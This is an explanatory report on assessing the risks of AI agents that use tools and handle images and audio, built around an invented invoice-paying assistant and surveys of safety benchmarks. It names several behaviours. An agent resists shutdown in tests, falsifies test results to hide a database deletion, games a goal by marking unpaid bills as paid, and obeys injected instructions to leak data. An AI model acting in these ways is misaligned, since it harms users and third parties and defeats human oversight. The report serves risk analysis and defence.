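# Risk assessment of generative AI that uses tools, acts, or works with images, audio and video

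## What changes when generative AI does more than answer in text?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video in response to an input. The systems that made it famous in 2022 and 2023 were mostly chatbots that answered typed questions in text, and much of the practice of assessing generative AI's risks developed around them. By late 2026, many systems also accept photographs and speech, some produce voices and video that pass for real, and some take actions such as browsing websites, running programs, sending emails and buying things.

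Systems that act are already consumer products. Meta launched a personal agent named Muse on 8 September 2026, and Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reported that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set one up by 21 October. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase above $200. The number of people who set up an agent can overstate how many use it. Internal data in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* showed that, some weeks after the launch, a little over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week. OpenAI's rival agents, called Dots, became available to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that notices a $300 price cut on a television its user recently bought, checks the shop's price-match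 policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Agents need access to do such things, and Parvez (2026), in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, lists emails, logins and calendar events among the things that both products can reach.

### Models, systems and agents

A model is different from a system, although everyday speech often treats them as the same thing. A model is the trained network that turns an input into an output. A system is the model together with its instructions, tools, permissions, filters and interface, where a permission is something the system is technically able to read, change, send or spend. *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026) describes a product that runs a model, Muse Spark, inside a private virtual machine (a computer simulated in software and walled off from others). The product also uses a separate agent, Sentinel, to help stop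 Muse from doing anything online that the user has not approved. Removing Sentinel would change the risk without changing the model.

Older definitions of an AI system can leave out tools and permissions, which are a large part of what an assessor needs to know about a system that can spend money. For example, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), an influential framework from Google DeepMind, defines an AI system as a base model, perhaps adapted by further training, with optional filters on its inputs and outputs.

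An agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps by making tool calls and reading their results. A tool call is a structured request by the model that other software carries out, such as a search, a payment or a command. Computer scientists have argued over the word "agent" for decades. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions, the earliest from 1995. In one of them, by Franklin and Graesser, an agent acts on its environment "so as to affect what it senses in the future". This fits systems that make tool calls well, because each action changes the information on which the next one depends.

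Suppose a small company sets up an invoice assistant. The assistant reads invoices that arrive by email, some of them as scanned images, and takes in voice messages from suppliers. It looks suppliers up on the web, and it can make payments from the company's account. The company is invented, but the product is not far-fetched: OpenAI has presented a version of Dots for accounting, according to InternetUA's *Meta та OpenAI просувають ШІ-агентів Muse і Dots для повсякденних завдань* (2026). Now put beside it a plain chatbot, into which the company's bookkeeper pastes the text of an invoice to ask what the charges mean. The same model could power both. In the assistant, it runs in a loop:

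1. The bookkeeper gives a goal: pay the invoices due this week. The scaffold, which is the software that runs the model repeatedly, supplies its tools and keeps its memory, joins this request to the standing instructions, a description of each tool and the new emails, and feeds all of it to the model.
2. The model produces output, much as a chatbot's model would. Part of that output is a tool call, which names a tool and gives its inputs: search the web for this supplier's name and address.
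3. The scaffold recognises the format, checks the request against the assistant's permissions and passes it to the search software, which carries it out.
4. The search results come back. The scaffold adds them to the record of everything so far and runs the model again on the longer record.
5. The new output may hold another tool call, this time a payment of €1,840 to the account number printed on the invoice. Or it may hold only a message telling the bookkeeper that the work is finished, in which case the loop ends.

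The added danger comes from the software that acts on the model's output at step three, since the output in itself is no more dangerous than a chatbot's reply. The loop also carries mistakes forward, so a digit misread in a scan at the start becomes an input to every later step. Outsiders' emails and web pages enter the same record as the bookkeeper's instructions, so a stranger can try to plant instructions there, an attack known as indirect prompt injection.

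Some agents don't need a purpose-built payment or search tool. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the example of Anthropic's Claude 3.5, which could process screenshots, move a cursor and click. Such an agent can use almost any program that a person can, which makes it much harder to list in advance what it can do.

### How images, sound and video enter and leave

A model works on numbers, so software must first convert its input into numbers. The software splits text into short fragments and turns each fragment into a list of numbers. For images, it often cuts the picture into small square patches and turns each patch into a list of the same length, so the model can process a scanned invoice together with the text of the email it was attached to. The model can read small print only if the image resolution is high enough.

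Sound can reach the model in two ways. A speech recogniser may first transcribe the voice message, so the model receives only the words, without the speaker's tone or the background noise. Alternatively, an encoder converts short slices of the recording directly into numbers, which preserve some of the tone. Video usually arrives as a sample of still frames, with or without the soundtrack, so the model receives no images of what happens between those frames.

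To produce an image or a sound, some models generate pieces of it one after another, just as they generate words, and a decoder turns the pieces into pixels or a sound wave. Diffusion models instead start from random noise and remove it in many small steps until a picture that fits the request remains. A system can also use a separate generator through a tool call.

A modality is a kind of input or output (text, image, audio or video). A multimodal system takes in or produces more than one modality, or a single modality other than text. Such a system may contain several models, each with its own faults. If a supplier says "don't pay the March invoice" in a voice message and the speech recogniser drops "don't", the invoice assistant can do every later step correctly and still pay a bill the supplier had withdrawn.

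Harm can also come from combining modalities. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of the caption "these smell bad", which is harmless beside a picture of a skunk but may be harassment beside a picture of a group of people. A filter that checks the caption and the picture separately could pass both.

### Where the harm happens

A chatbot's text usually does harm through somebody who reads it and acts on it, and that person may spot the problem before acting. If a chatbot tells a company's bookkeeper that a bogus late fee is legitimate, the company loses money only if the bookkeeper believes the explanation and pays. But abusive text can hurt people as they read it, and a secret is leaked as soon as it appears on the screen.

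When the invoice assistant makes a payment, money leaves the account once the bank's software accepts the request, without anyone having to read it. The bookkeeper can object beforehand only if someone designed the system to allow it. Developers of consumer agents do build in approval steps. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that US subscribers can approve a Dot's purchases through a feature called ChatGPT Wallet. How much protection such a step gives depends on whether the person still looks closely at each request after approving dozens that week.

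Generated images and voices can harm people who never used the system. Weidinger and colleagues describe an AI-generated image that circulated on Twitter in 2023 and led several news outlets to falsely report an explosion at the Pentagon. The US stock market dipped briefly, and people who sold shares during the dip lost money even though they had never used the image generator. Similar harm can occur with a single invoice. A fraudster clones a supplier's voice and leaves a message with new bank details, the invoice assistant takes in the message, and the payment goes to the fraudster. The supplier, who used neither the voice generator nor the assistant, goes unpaid.

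Weidinger and colleagues argued that multimodal systems bring new forms of existing risks but no new high-level areas of risk. Their six areas are representation and toxicity, misinformation, information and safety, malicious use, human autonomy and integrity, and socioeconomic and environmental harms. The claim is plausible for images and sound but fits agents less well. When the invoice assistant pays the wrong supplier through a simple error, no one has been misled and no one intended harm, and the error does not clearly fit any of the six areas.

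### Hazard, harm and risk

The vocabulary for sorting such cases is older than generative AI. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), written during public argument over nuclear power, distinguishes "hazard" from "risk". A hazard is a source of danger, such as the ocean. Crossing it in a rowboat carries a great risk, while crossing it on the liner Queen Elizabeth carries a small one. The paper expresses risk symbolically as hazard divided by safeguards, so more safeguards can make the risk as small as one likes but never zero. Awareness is also a safeguard, since a driver who knows about a hole around the corner is safer than one who does not.

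For the invoice assistant, the permission to make payments is a hazard. A cap on each payment and a rule that a person must approve new payees are safeguards. The harms could be lost money, an unpaid supplier, or a customer list sent to a stranger.

Kaplan and Garrick then defined risk as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each possible scenario *s* gets a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*, and the risk *R* is the whole set of these triplets:

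R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Here is a short list of scenarios for the invoice assistant. The figures are invented, and we assume for simplicity that at most one scenario happens in a year.

| Scenario | Probability in a year | Loss | Probability of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays a small bill twice | 20% | €500 | 21.1% |
| Misreads a scanned total and overpays | 1% | €10,000 | 1.1% |
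| Pays a forged invoice | 0.1% | €100,000 | 0.1% |

Many people use a simpler definition. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page in a university textbook, defines risk as the probability of an undesired event multiplied by its consequences. All three rows of the table then carry the same risk, €100 per year, yet the company would barely notice the first loss and might not survive the last. Kaplan and Garrick rejected multiplying the two for this reason and preferred to speak of probability "and" consequence. The table's last column adds up the probabilities from the bottom row upwards, and plotting it against the losses gives what they called a risk curve. If there are several kinds of damage, such as to money and privacy, the measure *x* can have several components.

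The obvious objection is that a list of scenarios is never complete. Critics of a well-known reactor safety study said they worried less about the scenarios it listed than about those its analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding a row for "other" scenarios and asking what probability to assign it. They noted that there is always one piece of evidence for this estimate, which is that nothing in the row has happened yet, since any scenario that had happened would be listed separately.

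For agents this evidence is thin, because the company learns little from a year without surprises if the developer has replaced the model twice in that time or the bookkeeper has connected a new tool. Developers also often make generative AI systems deliberately open-ended, and the same input can produce different outputs (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025, *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*). The "other" row for an agent should therefore be larger than an engineer is used to, though nobody can say by how much.

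Kaplan and Garrick also distinguished frequency, the result of repeated trials, from probability, which they treated as a degree of belief. If the invoice assistant pays the wrong account in 3 of 1,000 trial runs, the frequency is 0.3%. The probability that it will do so at a particular company next year is a judgment based on both the tr
ial results and what is known about how closely the trial invoices resemble the company's own.

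Risk assessment consists of identifying hazards, estimating how likely and how severe the harms are, and judging whether the risk is acceptable. The estimates alone don't determine that judgement, since two companies could agree on every figure and still decide differently if only one has financial reserves.

### Three layers of evaluation

An evaluation is a test or study that measures what a system can do, tends to do or causes. It is one input to a risk assessment and cannot replace it. In a directed evaluation, as Weidinger and colleagues describe it in their 2023 framework, the evaluator picks a target, turns it into something observable, measures it, and compares the result with a standard of what is good or safe enough. In an exploratory evaluation, people probe a system to see what they find. Weidinger and colleagues consider no evaluation neutral, because choosing the target and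 the standard involves values as well as technique.

The framework sorts evaluations into three layers, each covering more of the context around the system, and uses misinformation as its worked example. At the capability layer, evaluators study the system and its technical parts, and ask how often it produces false statements. At the human interaction layer, they study the people who use the system or see its output. Whether a false statement deceives anyone depends on who reads it, the setting, and whether a label marks it as synthetic. At the systemic impact layer, they study society, the economy and the natural environment, and ask whether false output at scale damages public knowledge or trust in the media. Evaluators can work on all three layers at once rather than in sequence. Most of the evaluations that the 2023 survey found were at the capability layer, and three-quarters targeted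 text.

For the chatbot that explains invoices, tests at the capability layer measure how often the explanation is wrong, and studies at the human interaction layer examine whether bookkeepers believe wrong explanations. For the invoice assistant, capability tests would count misread totals and payments to the wrong account. A human interaction study would follow bookkeepers for months as they approve payments, because people may check less carefully after a long run of correct requests. At the systemic layer, one concern is that if thousands of companies use the same assistant, a single forged layout that fools it will work on all of them.

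An agent changes how much each evaluation layer matters. When it pays invoices without asking, nobody can catch an error before the money is sent, so its error rate in a capability test is closer to the rate of loss. But the loss also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many forged invoices arrive, whether the bank can recall a payment and how high the company has set the payment cap. The human interaction layer also misses some of the people affected, such as a supplier who goes unpaid, because it covers only people who use the system or encounter its output.

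Some risks become visible only once a system is in use. Weidinger and colleagues (2025) compare AI testing with medicine, where trials before release are followed by monitoring for side effects. For example, reports to a US database of adverse events helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. Health authorities responded with a warning and adjusted dosage advice for the most affected group, males aged 12 to 17. Similarly, an AI invoice assistant that did well on a thousand tidy invoices in spring may by autumn be handling new suppliers, unfamiliar layouts and a type of fraud that did not exist when the developer wrote the test.

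## How far has risk assessment centred on text chatbots, and why?

Three-quarters of the safety evaluations that Weidinger and colleagues counted in 2023 targeted text output. According to DeepMind's public summary of the work, *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023), 85.6% of the evaluations were at the capability layer, 9.1% at the human interaction layer and 5.3% at the systemic impact layer. At least six in ten evaluations therefore checked text output without studying the people who read it or the society around them.

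Those percentages are three years old. Researchers have since built dozens of safety tests for agents, so the figures describe where the field started better than where it is in late 2026. They also cover less than they first appear to.

### What the counts measured

Weidinger and colleagues, together with their reviewers, listed every safety evaluation they knew of up to 10 October 2023, without assuming that the list was complete. An evaluation could be a dataset with a metric, or the use of a method such as red teaming, in which people try to provoke a system into misbehaving. It was included only if someone had published results from applying it to a generative AI system.

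Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, searched more systematically. They searched Google Scholar, Web of Science and the websites of AI policy organisations, read developers' system cards (published accounts of a system's tests, risks and safeguards), followed citations and invited submissions. They found more than 200 evaluations published between January 2018 and 15 December 2023. Only four dealt with audio output and none with video. Tests for harmful video existed, such as tests for hate speech on YouTube, but the team found none that had been applied to generative AI. Thirteen of the paper's sixteen authors had also worked on the first count, so the second extends it and is not an independent check.

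Few tests existed for audio, even though it could cause harm. Rauh and colleagues pointed out that training recordings probably contain more of some voices and dialects than others, so a voice generator may work less well for some speakers. Researchers had documented this kind of disparity in speech recognition but had no tool for measuring it in generative AI.

Both teams classified evaluations by the system's output, regardless of its input, so a test that shows a model a scanned invoice and checks the total it writes down counts as a text evaluation. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledged this limit and suggested that later surveys separate image-to-text tests from text-to-text ones. Until one does, readers cannot tell from the 75% figure how well evaluators had covered the understanding of images or speech. The coding scheme also had categories for modality, risk area and layer but none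 for actions. Because a tool call is itself text, a test of whether an agent pays the right supplier would probably have counted as a text evaluation too.

A large number of tests does not guarantee broad coverage. Rauh and colleagues found 95 evaluations of representation and toxicity harms, and 23% of them measured bias through associations between occupations and two genders. A count of datasets also does not reflect their size. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 144 open datasets for the safety of language models, ranging from 40 to 21.5 million prompts.

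Röttger and colleagues included only text datasets. They left out datasets for images, audio, multimodal models and code generation, but cited examples of each and called them natural extensions for future work. They were most interested in text datasets that fit a chat format, because people usually used language models through text chat. *The Scales of Justitia* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is likewise a comprehensive survey of safety evaluation for language models, organised around toxicity, robustness, ethics, bias and truthfulness. These choices are reasonable for reviews of language models, and would mislead only a reader who assumes that such a review covers AI safety in general, or who cites its lack of audio tests as evidence that none exist.

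### The literature on ethics and governance

Writing on ethics also leaned towards text, but it gave generated images plenty of attention. *Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI* (Hagendorff, 2024) is a scoping review of 179 documents, found through a search of work from 2021 onwards, citations and later monitoring. It identified 378 distinct ethical issues in 19 topic areas. Most of the discussion concerned language models and text-to-image models, and it rarely covered multimodal models or agents. The search kept only the first 25 or 50 results for each query, so it may have missed less prominent work on multimodal models and agents.

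Hagendorff also complained that papers looking beyond language and image models often turned to "fictitious threats", such as power-seeking and the evasion of shutdown. The word "fictitious" is now harder to defend. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on 13 models, with more than 100,000 trials, in which xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 97% of its trials. These were tests rather than incidents, but they gave evaluators behaviour they could measure.

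On governance, one set of numbers looks starker than it is. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, searched for work from 2020 to 2025 with phrases such as "agentic AI governance". They began with over 3,000 papers and finished with 21. The steps between matter:

| Step | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Initial search | over 3,000 |
| Keep papers specifically about AI governance | about 995 |
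| Remove 552 on physical devices such as self-driving cars and drones | about 443 |
| Remove 389 on generative, conversational or traditional AI | 54 |
| Remove 33 without formal peer review | 21 |

Raji and Bashir excluded papers on generative AI by design, so the fall from 3,000 papers to 21 is not evidence that scholars wrote about chatbots and neglected agents. Some of the 389 may well discuss chatbots that use tools. The last step also risks losing useful work, which in a young field often appears first as a preprint or a report. Of the 21 remaining papers, 16 date from 2025, and Raji and Bashir label only one as empirical, a study of what practitioners think about governing agents in business processes. The peer-reviewed literature on governing agents was therefore new and mostly conceptual. Raji and Bashir knew of only one governance framework written specifically for agents, which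 Singapore released in January 2026.

### Why text came first

One explanation is that text chatbots reached the public first and were easy to access. Rauh and colleagues inferred that the rapid adoption of language models may have prompted more research into their risks, and that wide access and the immediacy of text-related risks likely shaped which tests people built. The timing fits, since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and Röttger and colleagues found 17 text datasets from 2022, 43 from 2023 and 59 from 2024.

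But chatbots' early spread and easy access probably explain why safety testing grew so fast better than they explain why so much of it concerned text. The oldest datasets in the same review date from 2018, years before ChatGPT, and measured gender bias in software that works out whom a pronoun refers to. Hagendorff also credits simple browser interfaces with the breakthrough of Stable Diffusion and Midjourney as well as ChatGPT, yet there were still few tests of generated images.

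There is firmer evidence that text testing is cheap. HolisticBias, a dataset described by Röttger and colleagues, fills 26 sentence templates with about 600 descriptive terms in various combinations to make 459,800 test cases. Language models wrote all of the content in 21 of the 102 datasets published since 2023. Models can also mark the answers, which saves the cost of human raters, and Rauh and colleagues reported that this kind of model-driven evaluation was still limited to text when they wrote. The cost advantage is therefore documented, but its effect on the choice of modality is still an inference. Rauh and colleagues linked practitioners' preference for automated benchmarks to the scarcity of studies that look beyond the model to its users and society, not to the focus on text.

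The usual explanation for why agents have been assessed less than chatbots is that an agent test needs an environment with files, websites or accounts to act on, while a chatbot test needs a list of questions. Li and colleagues cite a comparison from ToolEmu, a 2024 benchmark in which GPT-4 generates the replies that real tools would send back. Evaluation took about 15 minutes with these simulated replies, compared with about 8 hours in real sandboxes (isolated environments in which an agent can act safely). The simulation was less accurate, since human reviewers confirmed only 68.8% of the failures it found as real-world risks.

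That is good evidence of a cost, although it comes from one benchmark. It is harder to say whether the cost held back agent testing, because many researchers did not switch to the cheaper method once it existed. Of the 40 agent-safety benchmarks that Li and colleagues catalogued, one relies mainly on emulated tools and 34 use sandboxes, some with synthetic tools that are simpler to set up than real ones. Automatic scoring is possible for agents too. In 28 of the 40 benchmarks, fixed rules determine whether the agent behaved safely, for instance by checking the state of the environment afterwards.

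The best-documented explanation is that evaluators took their lists of risks, and often the tests themselves, from research on language models. Rauh and colleagues trace one case. In 2018 researchers built two datasets, Winogender and WinoBias, for the narrow pronoun problem mentioned above. Others then reused them as general measures of bias in large language models. The same framework inspired the bias checks in OpenAI's system card for the image generator DALL-E 2. Even researchers who built image tests from scratch still measured bias as an association between gender and occupation. Such tests would miss other harmful things a picture can convey, such as a standard of beauty.

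The same paper's risk list also follows earlier work on language models, taking its six areas from a 2021 taxonomy of their risks. Singapore's framework, by contrast, was written with agents in mind. According to Raji and Bashir, its list includes erroneous actions, unauthorised actions and disruption to connected systems. The invoice assistant's mistaken payment to the wrong supplier, which did not clearly fit any of the six older areas, counts as an erroneous action.

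Developers also tend to reuse older tests. Röttger and colleagues looked at publications accompanying 29 leading model releases and found that the five open safety datasets reported most often all dated from 2020 or 2022, although over two-thirds of the datasets in their review appeared in 2023 or later. Such reuse explains why a focus on text persists, but the origin of that focus still has to be traced to the language researchers who built the first tests.

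A last explanation, that lawmakers drafted the rules before agents were common, is the weakest account of why research centred on text. Raji and Bashir relay the legal scholar Saloustrou's argument that the EU AI Act has vague criteria for what counts as an agent and is poorly suited to systems that make decisions beyond predefined limits. Neither paper offers evidence that this gap in the rules led evaluators to focus on text, and the pronoun datasets existed years before the Act.

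### How far agent testing has caught up

As of late 2026, safety researchers no longer overlook agents. Li and colleagues found two agent-safety benchmarks from 2023 and 40 in total by March 2026, with the sharpest growth in 2025. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, found 80 over much the same period. They ran a keyword search on the preprint server arXiv, excluded robotics, used a language model to discard papers that proposed no benchmark, and inspected the remaining 301 by hand. Li and colleagues searched several databases and conference proceedings, and included tests of robots in simulated homes. The two totals differ in scope, so they should not be added together. Either is substantial compared with the 144 text datasets that Röttger and colleagues found, which accumulated over six and a half years.

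The benchmarks cover some risks more than others. The table shows how many benchmarks Li and colleagues judged to have each risk as a primary target. A benchmark can have more than one primary target. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Risk | Benchmarks | What it could mean for the invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Several agents interacting | 9 | A supplier's agent talks it into paying a disputed bill |
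| Memory and stored data | 7 | A false account number saved in March misdirects a payment in June |
| Autonomy and loss of control | 6 | It continues paying after the bookkeeper tells it to stop |
| Privacy | 6 | It emails the customer list to a stranger |
| Indirect prompt injection | 5 | It obeys instructions hidden in an invoice |
| Tool misuse | 5 | It enters the wrong amount |
| Deliberate misuse | 4 | An employee uses it to forge invoices |
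| Pursuing a goal by unacceptable means | 4 | Told to reduce late payments, it marks unpaid bills as paid |
| Effects on the surroundings | 3 | No close match, as all three test robots or similar agents in simulators |
| Robustness | 0 | It pays one invoice correctly and fails when the wording changes slightly |

The zero for robustness is the most surprising entry in the table. Seven benchmarks touch on robustness, but none mainly tests whether an agent behaves consistently when someone rephrases a task, or whether an early mistake grows over later steps. For a company whose assistant handles hundreds of ordinary invoices, these failures may matter more than risks like collusion between agents, which several of the nine benchmarks at the top of the table address.

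Only five of the 40 benchmarks test agents in realistic conditions, either in containers (isolated environments with working software) or on live systems. Li and colleagues report that agents consistently behave unsafely more often in more realistic benchmarks than in less realistic ones testing similar risks. If that pattern is general, much of the existing evidence understates how often agents behave unsafely. Also, 24 of the 40 benchmarks measure only safety, so a useless agent that refused every task could get a perfect score.

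Li and colleagues also ran 12 models through four of the benchmarks and compared the resulting safety rankings. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was only 0.10. Some disagreement is expected because the four benchmarks cover three different kinds of risk, and a model that refuses a criminal's request may still obey an instruction hidden in an email. Still, a buyer who chose the safest model in one ranking could end up with one that does poorly in another.

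Of the 80 benchmarks Hong and colleagues examined, 61% gave no security or safety requirements for the agent to follow, and another 24% gave only broad goals, such as an instruction to refuse anything "unsafe" without defining the term. Only about one in seven stated rules precise enough to check, such as a rule that an airline's agent may not help with a booking once the passenger has flown part of the journey. A company that wants to know whether its assistant will ever pay a new supplier without approval needs a similarly precise rule. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) adds that test cases generated by prompting a model tend to reveal obvious, well-anticipated failures and leave out rare but valid interactions.

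Neither survey of agent benchmarks can update the old figure of 9.1% for human interaction, because neither looked for studies of people supervising agents. Li and colleagues code each benchmark on six features of its method, and Hong and colleagues code the type of agent and the precision of its rules, but neither survey records whether the agent has to deal with pictures or sound. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026), a smaller survey, gathered 44 benchmarks of agents' problem-solving ability, released between February 2023 and February 2026, and found that most were for text-only agents and a few also supported multimodal ones. That collection is not exhaustive and deliberately leaves out safety, but it suggests that agent testing has kept some of the old preference for text as it has grown. That would leave fewer relevant tests for a company whose assistant reads scanned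 invoices and listens to voice messages.

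## How are the hazards of a particular agent identified?

Before testing its invoice assistant, a company has to work out what could go wrong, since nobody can test for everything. Security engineers call this step threat modelling. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from an international community of software-security practitioners, starts from the field's standard questions, including "What are we working on?" and "What can go wrong?"

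Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, gives a compact way to answer the question about what the company is working on. Goel describes an agent as

A = (M, T, E, P)

where M is the model, T the set of tools, E the environment in which the tools run, and P the authority and privileges available to the agent. The invoice assistant and the chatbot that explains invoices can share M and differ in everything else. Goel argues that the danger comes from authority beyond what the task needs, particularly when strangers can influence how the agent uses it.

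### Taking an inventory

The inventory starts with every tool and what it technically allows, which is often more than the job requires. The company may want its assistant only to pay bills, but if the bank connection also lets it set up standing orders, that goes on the list. Programs also often inherit passwords, network access and other privileges from the environment they run in, without anyone having chosen to grant them. Goel calls this ambient authority. An agent can also affect systems outside its own environment. Goel describes a coding agent in a sandbox that can start an automated release process, which then runs with the passwords for the live product. In *Governing AI Agents*, a working paper that draws on interviews with people at AI companies and research organisations, Mohanty (2026) warns that agents working through a computer's screen may override permission settings that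 a user chose in an individual app.

Agents sometimes use tools they don't need. Goel gave five tools to an agent running on GPT-5.1 and ran it ten times in each of four situations without safeguards. In one situation, the agent used a general command line in four of ten runs, though the job required only reading and writing files. Ten runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely, since the result is statistically compatible with anything from about 12% to 74%, but they do show that an assessor should list a tool as a hazard even if the agent has no reason to use it.

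The assessor next considers what data the agent can reach. The assistant's inbox holds invoices, but may also hold salary queries and a confidential offer to buy a competitor. The assessor should compare the agent's access with that of each person who can give it instructions. In one of Goel's scenarios, an agent with company-wide credentials fetches documents for employees who have no right to open them. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, a program that someone with fewer privileges can trick into using its own.

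The assessor then asks who can put material in front of the agent. For the invoice assistant, that includes anyone who knows its email address or can leave a voice message, and the owner of any web page that appears in a supplier search. It also includes anyone who can influence what the assistant stores in its memory. OWASP describes an imaginary expenses agent that at first flags a fraudster's claims but comes to treat them as normal after seeing many slightly altered versions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) points out that a document an agent reads today can corrupt its memory and change its behaviour weeks later, in an unrelated task.

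For each action, the assessor also records who, if anyone, can undo it and how quickly they must act. A bank can sometimes recall a transfer if the recipient has not yet emptied the account, but nobody can recall a customer list emailed to a stranger. Mohanty relays an executive's account of agents that deleted an entire production codebase by mistake. Recovery from such a deletion depends on whether the company kept a backup the agents could not reach.

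Irreversible actions are more dangerous at the end of a long task, because there have been more chances for something to go wrong. One industry leader told Mohanty to think of the danger as the probability of error multiplied by the number of steps. That works as an approximation when errors are rare. If each of *n* steps fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one error is

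1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent takes 20 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 18%, close to the 20% from multiplying the error rate by the number of steps. With a 10% error rate, the chance is about 88%, while multiplication gives an impossible 200%. Real steps are not independent, though, and a later check can catch an earlier mistake.

The next entry records how much the agent does without approval and what the approver sees. If a request reads only "Pay Novak Ltd €1,840", the bookkeeper can't notice that the account number has changed. Attackers can also target the approval step. In another of OWASP's invented cases, an attacker gets the expenses agent to send reviewers thousands of trivial requests, until they approve a large fraudulent one without looking.

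The inventory ends with the people the agent's actions could affect, including those who never interacted with it. For the invoice assistant, they include suppliers, customers whose details are in the inbox, and the bookkeeper, who may be blamed for its mistakes.

### Four sources of harm

Suppose an assistant pays €1,840 into the wrong account. An employee may have told it to pay a sham supplier, which is misuse. A stranger may have hidden an instruction in an invoice, which is hijacking. Or the assistant may have confused two suppliers with similar names and made a payment nobody wanted. The log could show the same tool call in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Requiring a second signature helps against a dishonest employee, limiting what the assistant can do after reading a stranger's email helps against hijacking, and matching each payment to a purchase order helps against confusion.

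An agent's own failures include more than accidental errors. An assistant that marks unpaid bills as paid to reduce late payments may have read every figure correctly. OWASP lists this behaviour separately from hallucination because it comes from how the agent pursues its goal, not from random error. Reading scanned invoices more accurately would therefore not prevent it.

Other harms arise only when many agents are in use. For example, the assistants of several hundred companies might read the same false report that a supplier is close to bankruptcy, and each might withhold payment until the matter is clear. Each delay is prudent on its own, but together they could leave the supplier without cash and make the report come true. This could happen without anyone misusing or hijacking an assistant, and testing a single copy would reveal nothing wrong. No single company can see this hazard from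 its own records, so someone who can observe many customers, such as the developer or a regulator, has to look for it.

Real incidents are not always easy to classify. Replit's coding agent deleted a real database and produced false test results that hid the failure. OWASP's guide lists this under supply-chain compromise, while *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), a shorter list that OWASP released in the same month, gives it as an example of a rogue agent. In another incident, an attacker slipped a destructive instruction into Amazon's Q coding agent. The guide lists this as supply-chain compromise too, but the shorter list puts it under tool misuse. Classifying incidents by where the harm came from is clearer, because an outsider caused the Amazon incident and the Replit agent failed without one.

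### The invoice assistant's hazards

The table below applies the inventory to the invoice assistant. In these invented examples, the bookkeeper must approve every new payee, and the assistant cannot change the bank details the company has on file.

| Tool or permission | Possible failure | Source | Who is harmed | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read scanned invoices | Reads €1,840 as €7,840 and overpays | Agent's own failure | The company | Usually, if the supplier is honest |
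| Take in voice messages | Accepts a cloned voice and asks the bookkeeper to approve a "new account" for a real supplier | Outsider | The supplier and the company | Only if the bank acts in time |
| Search the web | Confuses a supplier with a bankrupt firm of the same name and withholds payment | Agent's own failure | The supplier | Yes, but the supplier may have missed its own bills |
| Send email | Follows hidden text in an invoice and sends out the customer list | Outsider | Customers | No |
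| Make payments | Pays an employee's sham company, which the bookkeeper approved months ago | User | The company | Perhaps, through the courts |
| Keep a memory | Stores a false rule that small bills need no purchase order | Outsider or agent's own failure | The company | The rule, yes; past payments, one by one |
| Search and pay, at many companies | Holds back payment after the same false report | Many agents | The supplier and its staff | Not after a bankruptcy |

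Email is the only tool with an unqualified "no", and it does not move money. A company that protected its assistant only by capping payments would miss the hazard from email.

A table like this also depends on what the assessor can imagine. Published descriptions of agents can suggest rows the assessor would not have thought of, though each description has gaps too.

### What published descriptions catch and miss

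Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe an agent by four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5. Autonomy is how far it acts without outside direction. Efficacy is its power to change its surroundings. Goal complexity is how well it can break a goal into parts and balance them, and generality is the range of tasks it can handle. They rated four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
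|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy, but AlphaGo can affect only a game. Separating autonomy from efficacy makes that difference visible.

The efficacy score combines how much an agent can change with whether it acts in a simulation, through people, or directly on physical objects. The invoice assistant's payments fit none of these well, because no person acts between the tool call and the transfer, and nothing physical moves. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do discuss software that executes trades worth millions, and accept that their matrix may need further dimensions such as reversibility. Reversibility would be the most useful addition for agents that work in banking, email and cloud software.

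Fina's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Risk Management Framework* outlines a procedure in which developers rate each risk against nearly the same four dimensions. Its worked example is the risk that people form one-sided emotional attachments to simulated characters, which scores high on autonomy and on the complexity of the agent's goals. A list of security threats could easily omit this harm, but rating against the dimensions did not identify it either, because the assessor had to think of the harm before rating it.

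Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, use four characteristics that make a system more of an agent, especially in combination:

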